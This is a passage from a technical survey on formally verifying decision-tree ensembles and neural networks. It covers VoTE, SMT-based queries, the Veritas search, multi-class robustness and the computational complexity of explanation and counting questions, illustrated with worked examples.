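Deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. Adding noisy copies of the training data raised the deeper forest's share of robust cases to only 32.7%, and verification then took almost 15 hours. Without the noise, many branches ended before the maximum depth, so there were fewer combinations to check.

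Listing every box takes too long on images once there are more than a few trees. On images of digits with 784 pixels, VoTE could list the boxes of four trees of depth 10, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped a run with five trees after 72 hours. Two trees rule out combinations of leaves only if they test some of the same features, as both trees in the small example test A₁. With 784 pixels, trees share few features, so almost every combination remains possible. To check robustness on digits, the researchers let only a 5-by-5 block of pixels vary at a time.

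VoTE also has a shortcut for bounding outputs, which adds up the smallest leaf value in every tree for a lower bound and the largest for an upper bound. This takes time proportional to the number of leaves, and the true range always lies within these bounds. This shortcut proved within a fraction of a second that the random forests' probabilities stay between 0 and 1. For the boosted ensembles, the bounds were too wide, so VoTE had to return to listing boxes.

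### Arbitrary questions as logical constraints

Devos and colleagues, whose monotonicity check appeared in the opening section, give the ensemble to an SMT solver together with any question that the user can write as a logical formula. They list five kinds:

1. Can a slight change to a correctly classified instance make the classifier mislabel it?
2. Can we change an instance so that it gets a particular label?
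3. Can changing one particular feature have an outsized or unwanted effect on the prediction?
4. Do two instances exist that agree on every feature but one and get wildly different predictions?
5. Can we complete a partly described instance so that it gets a certain label?

Each tree becomes a nested choice: either a test holds and the left branch applies, or the test fails and the right branch applies. With W₁ and W₂ for the trees' outputs and F for the total, the two-tree example becomes:

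(A₁ < 5 and W₁ = 1) or (A₁ ≥ 5 and W₁ = 2)

(A₂ and ((A₁ < 3 and W₂ = 3) or (A₁ ≥ 3 and W₂ = 4))) or (not A₂ and W₂ = 5)

F = W₁ + W₂

Devos and colleagues ask whether A₁ can be below 2 while the output exceeds 5, which adds the constraints A₁ < 2 and F > 5. The first constraint forces W₁ = 1, so W₂ must be more than 4. Only the leaf with output 5 qualifies, and it requires A₂ to be false. The solver can therefore return "yes" with A₁ = 1 and A₂ false, which gives an output of 1 + 5 = 6.

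Queries about two instances use two copies of the ensemble, as the monotonicity check does. One example is to find two instances that differ in exactly one feature and whose outputs differ by 2. The instance just found has an output of 6, and making A₂ true lowers the output to 4, so the original and changed instances are a solution.

Users can also add background knowledge about which inputs make sense. Some of it comes from the subject, such as the fact that a cross in football has to end in the opponent's penalty area. Some comes from the way the data are stored. If a text classifier has features for "breaking news", "breaking" and "news", the first can't be true unless the other two are. Kantchelian and colleagues had already shown how to write one common rule of this kind, that exactly one of several yes-or-no features must be true.

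Without such constraints, a solver may find extreme outputs by combining leaves that are logically compatible but that no real input would reach together. Suppose that in the two-tree example A₂ is always true when A₁ is below 2. The answer then changes from "yes" to "no", because the only leaf that worked requires A₂ to be false. A mistaken constraint is dangerous because it can exclude real inputs and make a false property look proven.

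### Pruning and dividing the problem

Solvers often struggle with a full ensemble, so Devos and colleagues reduce the number of leaves before calling one. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. **Prune.** Remove every branch that the question, the background knowledge or the current part of the input space makes unreachable. A question about men aged 32 or older, for example, never needs the branch for ages below 23.
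2. **Solve.** Give the remaining problem to the SMT solver with a time limit. If it finishes, record its answer.
3. **Divide.** If time runs out, split the inputs in two at one of the thresholds in the trees and start again on each half.

To choose a split, the algorithm counts the leaves that become unreachable in each half and picks the threshold with the highest total. Splitting the small example at A₁ = 5 removes Tree 1's second leaf from the lower half. It removes Tree 1's first leaf and the leaf with output 3 from the upper half. The two halves are independent, so separate computers can work on them.

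This resembles branch and bound for neural networks, but it uses a solver instead of a bounding method on each part. The overall answer is "yes" as soon as the solver finds one part with that answer, and "no" only after it has ruled out every part.

If the user stops the algorithm early, each completed "no" answer still proves that its part of the input space contains no counterexample. Any unsolved part may or may not contain one, but repeated splitting there shows where the question is hard. A domain expert can look at the ranges of values in that part and may recognise inputs that are impossible or irrelevant. The expert can then use background knowledge to exclude those inputs, or change the question.

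Devos and colleagues tested the two techniques on 50 tasks about digits and 50 about video titles. Pruning was enough for the digit tasks, because allowing only small pixel changes removed about 80% of the roughly 5,000 leaves. The title tasks left more of the input space open, and some timed out with pruning alone, but adding division eliminated the timeouts.

### Questions about digits, incomes and video titles

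The digit study used a boosted ensemble of 50 trees with an error rate of 2.66%. Devos and colleagues ran 2,250 queries, trying to turn each of 250 images into each of the nine other digits. Each pixel could change by less than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

They compared their solver-based method with the leading one at the time, a 2019 method by Chen and colleagues that calculates bounds and sometimes returns only "maybe". Whenever no suitable image existed, the solver-based method proved it. Chen's method failed to prove it in 5.7% of cases, although the paper is unclear about whether that is a share of these queries or of all 2,250.

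A second set of 2,250 queries required each pixel to change by less than 75 and all the changes to total less than 3,000. The ensemble also had to give the original digit a probability of at most 1% and the new one at least 99%. In 36.3% of cases, the solver proved that no such image existed while Chen and colleagues' method returned "maybe". That method ignores the total limit and the required probabilities, so this result reflects the wider range of queries that the solver can express. Each query took between 10 and 45 seconds.

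For the income study, Devos and colleagues trained an ensemble of 30 trees on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was 86.7% accurate. They then searched for two people who differ only in sex, such that the ensemble's predicted probability of earning less than $50,000 is at least p for one and at most 1 − p for the other.

For p up to 0.8, the solver found such pairs fairly easily. At 0.8, the ensemble assigns one person at least an 80% chance of a low income and an otherwise identical person at most 20%. For p above 0.85, the solver proved that no such pair exists. Between 0.8 and 0.85, it reached the 20-minute limit without an answer. Problems of this kind commonly have a hard range between the easy "yes" answers and the easy "no" answers.

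NPAQ's census study, described earlier, estimated how often changing a person's sex changes the prediction. This query measures the largest possible difference for any pair, including people who may not exist. A classifier could have one extreme pair and treat nearly everyone else equally, so neither figure can replace the other.

The video study used an ensemble that predicts a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. The ensemble's average error is 0.38 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.4. The query was for a set of fewer than 12 words in which a single word changes the predicted views by a factor of 100.

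One query required the words "night", "talk" and "show", and in its result, adding "remix" raised the prediction from 200,000 views to 30 million. In another result, adding "no" to a set that included "breaking", "news" and "channel" raised it from 100,000 to 100 million. In a third, adding "Christmas" lowered it from a million to 1,000. A model with a good average error on test videos can still make absurd predictions for unusual combinations of words.

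In football, the researchers examined an ensemble trained on 1.1 million actions that predicts a team's chance of scoring soon. They asked whether it could predict a chance above 10% after two actions that include a backward pass in midfield. The solver proved that this is impossible when both actions are passes, but it found several examples with a pass followed by a dribble. One possible explanation is that the backward pass moves the ball to a player with space to advance.

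### Veritas and the search for the largest output

An SMT solver that runs out of time gives no indication of how close it came to an answer. Several other tools from the period handled only one kind of question. For example, Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, track boxes of inputs through an ensemble to check robustness. Later in 2020, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced Veritas, which covers many kinds of question and improves its bounds for as long as it runs. It treats each question as one optimisation problem:

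maximise T₂(x₂) − T₁(x₁) over all x₁ and x₂ that satisfy C(x₁, x₂).

T₁ and T₂ are ensembles, which may be the same, and C is a condition on the two inputs. To find the highest output of a single ensemble, the user sets T₁ to 0 everywhere. To check local robustness for a rejected instance, the user also restricts x₂ to inputs near that instance, and a negative maximum proves that none of those inputs is accepted. For a fairness question, T₁ and T₂ are the same ensemble, and C requires x₁ and x₂ to differ only in a protected feature such as sex.

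Veritas builds a combination of leaves one tree at a time and keeps only leaves whose boxes overlap. Three trees from a later paper, *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024), show how the search works. They vote for one of three classes according to a person's age, height in centimetres and body mass index (BMI).

| Tree | Leaf | Votes for classes 0, 1, 2 | Class 0 minus class 1 |
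|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | age below 40 | 5, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 1 | age 40 or more | 5, 18, 12 | −13 |
| 2 | height below 200 | 2, 3, 13 | −1 |
| 2 | height 200 or more, age below 50 | 3, 17, 3 | −14 |
| 2 | height 200 or more, age 50 or more | 5, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 3 | BMI below 28 | 8, 1, 1 | 7 |
| 3 | BMI 28 or more, height below 200 | 1, 2, 13 | −1 |
| 3 | BMI 28 or more, height 200 or more | 1, 17, 2 | −16 |

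Suppose we want the largest possible lead of class 0 over class 1. Adding the best leaf of each tree gives 3 + 5 + 7 = 15, but nobody is both under 40 and at least 50. Veritas instead calculates

upper bound = sum of the leaves chosen so far + the largest compatible leaf of each remaining tree.

It always extends the partial combination with the highest bound:

| Leaves chosen | Sum so far | Best remaining leaves | Upper bound |
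|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 + 5 + 7 | 15 |
| age below 40 | 3 | −1 + 7 | 9 |
| age 40 or more | −13 | 5 + 7 | −1 |
| age below 40, height below 200 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| age below 40, height 200 or more | −11 | 7 | −4 |
| age below 40, height below 200, BMI below 28 | 9 | none | 9 |
| age below 40, height below 200, BMI 28 or more | 1 | none | 1 |

The answer is 9. The search never had to extend the combinations that start with an age of 40 or more, because none of them can exceed −1.

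The bound is never too low, because each remaining tree must end at a leaf compatible with those already chosen and so can't add more than its largest compatible leaf. It can be too high, because the best leaves of two remaining trees may conflict. Every complete combination not yet examined extends some partial combination on the list, so the highest bound on the list is always an upper bound on the true maximum. Once a complete combination has the highest bound, no other combination can have a higher output.

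Any complete combination also gives a lower bound, since the maximum is at least as high as the output for any actual input. To find complete combinations sooner, Veritas can multiply the estimate for the remaining trees by a number ε between 0 and 1, which ranks partial combinations with many undecided trees lower. It can then raise ε step by step to look for complete combinations with higher outputs.

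Devos and colleagues state that the true maximum is at most the output found this way divided by ε. That holds if the sums of chosen leaves can't be negative, but it can fail otherwise. Veritas doesn't need this upper bound, because the ordinary search already provides one. Devos, Meert and Davis prefer the ordinary search's upper bounds in the version published a year later, *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2021), because those bounds usually improve faster and more smoothly.

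For questions about two inputs, the search keeps two combinations and extends them in turn. It uses the largest compatible leaves for T₂ and the smallest for T₁, since T₁'s output is subtracted. It drops any partial combination that violates C.

### How well Veritas performed

The 2020 paper compares Veritas with Chen and colleagues' method, which it calls Merge. Merge starts with each tree's leaves as a separate group and repeatedly joins groups, keeping only compatible combinations. Adding the highest value from each group gives an upper bound, which tightens as groups merge. But the groups grow exponentially, so Merge often stalls after a few rounds. It produces a concrete input only if it finishes.

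The first comparison measured how far the pixels of a digit image must change before an ensemble of 50 trees prefers another given digit. Each of 1,260 searches adjusted the distance in ten steps, with up to ten seconds for each bound. Veritas calculated a better upper bound on the output than Merge in every case, which led to a better lower bound on the distance in 15.5% of the searches and the same one in the rest. In 99% of the searches, Veritas could prove that its distance was the exact minimum. In 59% of the 12,600 calculations, it reached Merge's best bound more than 1,000 times faster than Merge.

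The second comparison used 2,160 random questions for each of four datasets, which covered insurance claims, house prices, forests and particle physics. Each question was to find the highest output of an ensemble of 25 to 500 trees when some features were restricted to certain ranges. With a 30-second limit, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as Merge.

The gap between Veritas's upper and lower bounds was at most half of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three of the datasets, and in 69% of cases on the particle physics data. Merge achieved such a gap in only 3% to 11% of cases, but this comparison somewhat favours Veritas, because Merge was designed to give only upper bounds and Devos and colleagues had to add a simple lower bound themselves. Comparing only the upper bounds is fairer, and Veritas's was better every time.

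The Veritas paper uses the video titles again, with an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 10. For a title containing "epic" and "challenge", Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" multiplies the predicted views by almost 100,000. Merge can't answer this query because it can't limit the number of added words.

### Classifiers with more than two labels

Veritas and similar tools were built for two labels. To find out whether an ensemble with three classes can ever predict class 0, earlier work checked separately whether class 0 can beat class 1 and whether it can beat class 2. If either answer is "no", class 0 can't win, but two "yes" answers don't prove that it can, because they may come from different inputs.

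Devos and colleagues constructed the three trees above as a counterexample. For a person aged 32 who is 175 cm tall with a BMI of 20, classes 0, 1 and 2 get 15, 6 and 18 votes, so class 0 beats class 1 but loses to class 2. At a height of 201 cm, the votes are 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2 but loses to class 1. No input lets class 0 beat both. On benchmark datasets, Devos and colleagues found that checking classes in pairs gave incorrect results 7% to 30% of the time.

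The mistake matters when the query specifies a target label. To show only that the original label can change, it is enough for any other class to score higher than the original. Veritas's earlier digit experiments specified a target but compared its score only with the original digit's, so the classifier could in principle have given the images they found a third label.

The new version maximises the lead of class 0 over its strongest rival:

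T₀(x) − the largest T_c(x) among the other classes c.

For its upper bound, it takes the most votes that class 0 can still get. It then works out the fewest votes that each rival can end up with and subtracts the largest of these minimums. The true lead can't be higher, since class 0 gets no more than its maximum and each rival no less than its minimum. Applying the bound to the example after choosing leaves in the first two trees gives:

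| Age | Height | Most votes for class 0 | Fewest votes for strongest rival | Bound on lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 40 | below 200 | 15 | 18 (class 2) | −3 |
| below 40 | 200 or more | 16 | 20 (class 1) | −4 |
| 40 or more | below 200 | 15 | 26 (class 2) | −11 |
| 40 up to 50 | 200 or more | 16 | 36 (class 1) | −20 |
| 50 or more | 200 or more | 18 | 19 (class 1) | −1 |

All five bounds are negative, which proves that the ensemble never chooses class 0. The search doesn't even have to split on BMI.

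### Easier ensembles and newer questions

Large ensembles remain difficult to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and finds that they grow exponentially with ensemble size. Boosted ensembles were generally faster to verify than random forests, as in VoTE's experiments, but in this study they were also less robust.

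One response is to train ensembles that are easy to verify, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues do in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024). The paper builds on earlier work on "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds for the same feature lie far apart. A small change to a feature can then cross a threshold in at most one tree, so a verifier doesn't have to consider every combination of leaves. For forests that decide by majority vote, this allows robustness to be checked in polynomial time, and the 2024 paper extends the approach to boosted trees. The advantage depends on the changes being small, so it doesn't apply to questions about the whole input space, such as the highest possible output. It also doesn't help with ensembles already trained in the usual way.

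Researchers still translate existing ensembles directly into solver constraints. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) does this for an ensemble that predicts whether the ground will move sideways in an earthquake, with 100 trees of depth 5 and 2,380 leaves in total. The encoding rounds every threshold and leaf value to the 32-bit format that the ensemble's software uses, so that the solver and the running program apply the same tests. However, the solver adds the leaf values exactly, while the program may round as it adds, so the two could classify an input differently if its score is very close to the decision threshold.

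*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions of a tree ensemble's input space where a small change to chosen features can flip the label. Its tool, XCount, represents the problem as an algebraic decision diagram, which has numbers instead of labels at its endpoints. XCount splits the problem into smaller ones and returns a count with a guaranteed error bound and confidence level. Other researchers compile whole random forests into circuits to answer questions about the reasons for their predictions.

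In the two-tree example, suppose an output of 6 or more means "accept". The thresholds divide A₁ into three ranges: below 3, from 3 up to 5, and 5 or more. Changing A₂ can flip the label in the first two ranges but not in the third, so two of the three ranges are sensitive to A₂. As with any unweighted count, the share of real inputs affected may be very different from two thirds.

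## How hard each kind of question is, from 2020

The tools described so far can answer some questions about networks with millions of parameters but struggle with others on much smaller networks, partly because some questions are inherently harder. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, whatever program is used. Barceló and colleagues applied it to trained classifiers. They counted one kind of classifier as more interpretable than another for a given question if that question is easier to answer about the first.

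### Five classes of questions

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. Finding the minimum change on a decision diagram is in P because the bottom-up calculation visits each node only once.

The question "Can at most k changes flip the label of x?" is in NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence checkable in polynomial time. Here the evidence is the changed instance, which takes one run of the classifier to check but may take far longer to find.

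"Do these features fix the label of x?" is in coNP, which means that every "no" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. The proof is one way of filling in the other features that changes the label. A "yes" may have no short proof, because it is a claim about every way of filling them in.

The question "Do some k features fix the label of x?" combines the two difficulties, because confirming even a correct guess of the features requires solving a coNP problem. Problems of the form "there is a choice such that for every completion ..." make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each level of this hierarchy adds another switch between "there is" and "for every".

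"How many completions does the classifier accept?" is in #P, which contains the counting versions of NP problems.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most theorists believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder, and that #P-complete problems are harder still, but nobody has proved any of this. Barceló and colleagues obtained these results for classifiers with binary features:

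| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The diagrams may test features in a different order on each path, as long as no path tests a feature twice, so they include all decision trees. The networks use ReLUs in their hidden layers. "Checking" a set of features means finding out whether it fixes the label, not whether it is minimal.

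No question is easier for multilayer networks than for diagrams or single neurons. Between those two, the question about smallest sufficient reasons is easier for single neurons, and counting is easier for diagrams.

### A greedy algorithm for one neuron

An algorithm can find the minimum change for an accepted instance of a single neuron by calculating how much changing each feature would lower the score. It then changes the features in order, starting with the one that lowers the score most, until the label flips.

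For the three-feature neuron at (A, B, C) = (1, 1, 0), the margin above the threshold is 1.58. Changing A lowers the margin by 1.15, changing C lowers it by 1.05, and changing B lowers it by 0.95. The algorithm changes A first, which leaves a margin of 0.43, and then C, which leaves −0.62. The neuron now rejects, so the minimum number of changes is two, which matches the table of all eight instances.

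The algorithm always finds the smallest set of changes that flips the label. Changing a feature lowers the score by the same amount whatever the other features are, so changing the k features with the largest effects lowers the score as much as any k changes can. If those k changes don't flip the label, no other set of k changes will.

The same order gives the smallest sufficient reason. Giving every feature its worst value produces the instance (0, 0, 1), with a margin of −1.57. Fixing A at 1 raises the worst-case margin to −0.42, and also fixing C at 0 raises it to 0.63. A = 1 and C = 0 together therefore guarantee acceptance, while no single feature does.

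In a network with hidden units, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, in y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises y by 1 if x₂ = 0 and lowers it by 1 if x₂ = 1. There is no fixed order to follow, so the greedy argument fails.

### How networks encode hard problems

Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-complete by translating a known NP-complete problem into it. For minimum changes, Barceló and colleagues use vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a graph so that every line has at least one chosen endpoint.

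The translation fits in a network with one hidden layer. Give the network one feature per point, equal to 1 if the point is chosen, and one hidden unit per line:

relu(1 − x_u − x_v).

This unit outputs 1 if neither endpoint u nor v is chosen, and 0 otherwise. The network accepts when its hidden units add up to 0. It rejects the instance whose features are all 0, and changing a feature to 1 adds one point to the chosen set. The minimum change required for that instance is therefore the size of the smallest cover.

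Suppose four points in a row are joined by the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Points 2 and 3 cover every line, and one point isn't enough because lines 1–2 and 3–4 share no endpoint. The smallest vertex cover therefore has two points, so the minimum change is 2. A fast algorithm for finding minimum changes on all networks would solve every vertex cover problem in the same way.

Barceló and colleagues' own construction is more general. For binary inputs, relu(1 − x) computes "not x", and relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "and". A network can therefore compute any logical formula without being much larger than the formula, so questions that are hard for formulas are also hard for networks. For example, deciding whether a formula is true for all values of its variables is coNP-complete, and it is the same as deciding whether a network's label is fixed when no features are fixed.

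Shi and colleagues prove a matching result for the minimum change. Deciding whether an instance needs more than k changes to flip its label is coNP-complete. Their proof takes a formula F with n variables and adds a new variable L to form "F or L". If F is always true, no number of changes can flip the label. If F is sometimes false, "F or L" is true for some values and false for others, so at most n + 1 changes are needed. An instance therefore needs more than n + 1 changes exactly when F is always true. Without L, a formula that is always false would give the same answer as one that is always true.

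Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, although checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is easy. Consider a tree that outputs the value of feature 1 if feature 3 is 1, and the value of feature 2 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1, 1), features 1 and 2 together guarantee the label, as do features 1 and 3, but no single feature does.

This small tree encodes a problem about three points with arrows 1 → 2 and 2 → 3. The task is to choose as few points as possible so that every other point receives an arrow from a chosen one. The smallest solutions are again {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Barceló and colleagues show how to build such a tree for any arrangement of arrows that has no cycles, and finding the smallest solution for these arrangements is NP-complete.

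For networks, checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, which raises the smallest-reason problem to Σ₂ᵖ. Barceló and colleagues start their proof from a problem about formulas whose solutions may use only certain variables. To stop a sufficient reason from using the other variables, they replace each of those with k + 1 copies and require k + 1 versions of the formula to hold at once. Fixing k features leaves at least one version with all its copies free, so fixing copies never helps.

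### Why counting is hard even for one neuron

The greedy algorithm finds the most extreme way to change k features, but counting depends on every combination. Suppose we have items weighing 2, 3 and 4 kilograms and a bag that holds 5. Five of the eight possible selections fit: nothing, each item alone, and the 2 with the 3. The other three weigh at least 6, so they are the selections accepted by the neuron

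2a + 3b + 4c ≥ 6.

Counting the instances the neuron accepts therefore means counting the selections that fit, which is the counting version of the knapsack problem and is #P-complete.

Comparing two such counts also shows whether any selection has a given weight. Five selections weigh at most 5 kilograms and four weigh at most 4, so exactly one weighs 5. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is already NP-complete.

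Counting is hard for single-layer models only when the weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, one can count by adding them one at a time and recording how many combinations give each total. Shi and colleagues use the same idea in their O(nW) grid of running totals. For multilayer networks, counting remains #P-complete even with small whole-number weights.

Approximate counting is also easier for a single neuron than for a multilayer network. Barceló and colleagues show that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can estimate a single neuron's count to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks. An estimate with a bounded percentage error must be 0 when the count is 0 and positive otherwise, so computing it would also decide whether the network accepts any input, which is an NP-complete problem. NPAQ,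 the approximate counter for binarized networks, relies on a SAT solver that may take exponential time, so it doesn't contradict this result.

Questions about averages are at least as hard as threshold questions about counts. Shi and colleagues prove that it is PP-hard to decide whether the part of a classifier's mean robustness that comes from accepted instances reaches a given value. The class PP contains yes-or-no questions about whether a count passes a threshold, and it includes all of NP.

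The proof joins a formula F, which has n variables, to a new variable L with "and". Setting L to 0 makes "F and L" false, so every accepted instance needs exactly one change to be rejected. For "(A or B) and L", three of the eight instances are accepted, and they contribute 3/8 to the mean number of changes. In general, the accepted instances contribute the number of solutions of F divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹, so anyone who can compute the mean can also count the solutions.

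### The largest change that keeps the label

Someone with a favourable decision may want to know how much could change without reversing it. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) studies the largest number of features that can change while the label stays the same. Like the minimum-change problem, this problem is in P for decision diagrams and single neurons, and NP-complete for multilayer networks.

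In their example, a neuron's output determines whether a job applicant is hired. The neuron computes 1 − 2p + 2s, where p is 1 for a part-time job and s is 1 if the applicant asks for less than $5,000 a month, and the applicant is hired if the result is at least 0. A third feature, on-site work, has a weight of 0. An applicant for a full-time, on-site job who asks for less than $5,000 a month scores 3.

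The greedy algorithm now starts with the changes that lower the score least. Switching to remote work doesn't lower the score, and either asking for more money or going part-time lowers it to 1. Doing both would lower it to −1, so the applicant can change at most two features and keep the offer. Those two are remote work and either a higher salary or part-time hours.

Alfano and colleagues also let users rank such alternatives. Someone who cares most about pay would choose the first. Confirming that no better alternative exists is coNP-complete for networks, but takes polynomial time for neurons and diagrams if the user gives one fixed ranking of features.

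### Questions about the whole classifier

A sufficient reason explains one decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, look instead for a set of features that determines the label of every instance, so that the remaining features never matter. One might expect this to be harder, but the result depends on the classifier:

| Smallest sufficient set for | Decision tree | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
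|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Every instance | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The question gets easier for trees and networks because there is only one minimal set, which contains exactly those features that can flip the label of at least one instance when changed alone. In the tree that outputs feature 1 or feature 2 depending on feature 3, all three features belong to the set. By contrast, the number of minimal sufficient reasons for a single instance can grow exponentially with the number of features.

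One can therefore test each feature separately, without searching through combinations. Bassan and colleagues note that, for a network, the number of verifier calls is proportional to the number of features.

For a single neuron, the question gets harder, because whether a feature ever matters can depend on an exact sum. Take the neuron

4a + 6b + 10c + d ≥ 15.

Feature d matters only if the other terms can add up to exactly 14, which they can, since 4 + 10 = 14. If the threshold were 13, they would have to add up to 12, which is impossible, so d would never matter. With many features, deciding whether one of them matters means solving a subset-sum problem.

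Counting completions has the same complexity for one instance as for the whole classifier, in all three kinds of classifiers that Bassan and colleagues study.

### Restricting the answer to realistic inputs

The minimum change may lead to an input that would never occur in practice. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) add a second classifier to decide which inputs are realistic, and they consider only those inputs. The question about both classifiers together is then typically at least as hard as the same question about the second classifier alone.

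Suppose a classifier gives x one label and every other instance the opposite label. Any change to x flips the label, so the nearest realistic counterexample is the nearest other input that the second classifier accepts. If the second classifier is a multilayer network, finding that input can mean solving a vertex cover problem, no matter how simple the first classifier is.

When a network is used to determine which inputs are realistic, finding the minimum change becomes NP-complete even for diagrams and single neurons. Finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both, and counting for diagrams goes from P to #P-complete.

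The greedy algorithm can fail when a second neuron determines which inputs are realistic. Suppose the first neuron accepts an input when 2a + 3b + 4c ≥ 5, and the second classifies it as realistic when 2a + 3b + 4c ≤ 5. Starting from all zeros, the greedy algorithm changes c and then b, which gives an unrealistic total of 7. Only changing a and b produces an input that is both accepted and realistic, with a total of exactly 5. Amir and colleagues use this kind of exact target to prove that the minimum-change problem is NP-complete for two neurons.

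This problem doesn't arise with two decision trees, because attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first gives a single, larger tree that handles both tasks. In practice, any test of realism is an approximation, and Amir and colleagues suggest studying whether particular approximations make the questions easier.

Excluding unrealistic inputs from counts and counterexamples, as advised earlier, makes the answers more useful, but it can also remove the guarantee of a fast algorithm.

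### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) covers classifiers that label an input by majority vote among the k closest stored examples. It proves that, with binary features, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for k = 1 and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for every odd k ≥ 3.

According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), the same problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks with continuous features, even when the other features can vary only within a small distance of their original values.

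Accepting a set of features that fixes the label for, say, 95% of completions instead of all of them does not necessarily simplify the task, because checking a candidate set then involves counting. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that finding such sets is NP^PP-hard for a class of logical formulas, and that the result extends to tree ensembles and neural networks. NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if answers to PP questions were available during the computation.

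*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers a different uncertainty, in which the network's parameters may differ slightly from their intended values. Without activation functions, a network computes a linear function plus a constant, so linear programming can answer questions about its inputs in polynomial time. But verifying even these networks is ∃ℝ-complete when their parameters are uncertain, however small the uncertainty. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Polynomials appear because the weights of successive layers multiply each other.

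### Worst cases and trained networks

All these results describe worst cases. If P and NP differ, NP-completeness means that no algorithm is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. In practice, networks aren't trained to encode vertex cover problems. Barceló and colleagues and Amir and colleagues both acknowledge this limitation.

Experience with solvers partly supports the objection. Reluplex and α,β-CROWN solved many queries on networks with far too many combinations of active and inactive units to check one by one, and Shi and colleagues compiled their digit classifiers into small diagrams.

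Parameterized complexity is a way to test the objection by looking for the quantity that makes a problem hard. If that quantity is small in practice, the worst case matters less. For instance, an algorithm can solve vertex cover in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, where k is the number of points allowed in the cover, so even a huge graph is manageable if k is small. Theorists believe that no comparable algorithm exists for clique, the problem of finding k points all joined to each other.

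Barceló and colleagues apply this idea to minimum changes in networks whose weights have few digits, treating k, the number of changes, as the small quantity. They show that the problem is hard in this finer sense even for networks with only six layers, so keeping k small probably doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm.

They also find that, if a standard conjecture about circuits of majority gates holds, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six. Ordinary complexity classes can't show this difference, because the problem is already NP-complete for networks with only a few layers.

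Verification is manageable for networks with very few inputs. A single layer of 100 ReLUs divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 regions on which the network is linear, so one can check each region in turn. With ten inputs, the limit is about 2 × 10¹³. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the running time of this brute-force enumeration depends on the number of inputs in essentially the best possible way. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the steep growth on all networks.

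*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hard networks are not rare exceptions that depend on exact weights. It uses smoothed analysis, which adds random noise to worst-case problems and studies whether they stay hard. This makes the hardness results harder to dismiss, but a trained network is not a worst-case network with noise added, so hard networks may still be unusual in practice.

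Experiments also show the growth that the theory predicts, in the diagrams for Shi and colleagues' high-precision neurons and in the verification times for large tree ensembles.

Difficulty in practice also roughly follows the order of the complexity classes. Verifiers have handled local robustness queries on far larger networks than those in NPAQ's counting experiments. Shi and colleagues expect such a gap, since NP lies within PP. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the robustness queries vary only one pixel and far more researchers have worked on robustness than on counting.

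A question's complexity class is a poor predictor of how long a single query will take. Counting is #P-complete even for one neuron, but practical with 256 inputs if the weights have only one or two digits. Local robustness is in an easier class, but some queries about it still time out.

When verification is too hard, one option is to change the classifier. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* suggests training methods that guarantee efficient verification, or special designs such as input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. Large-spread tree ensembles, whose thresholds are kept far apart, are another example of this approach.

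## Questions that compare two or more inputs, 2020 to 2026

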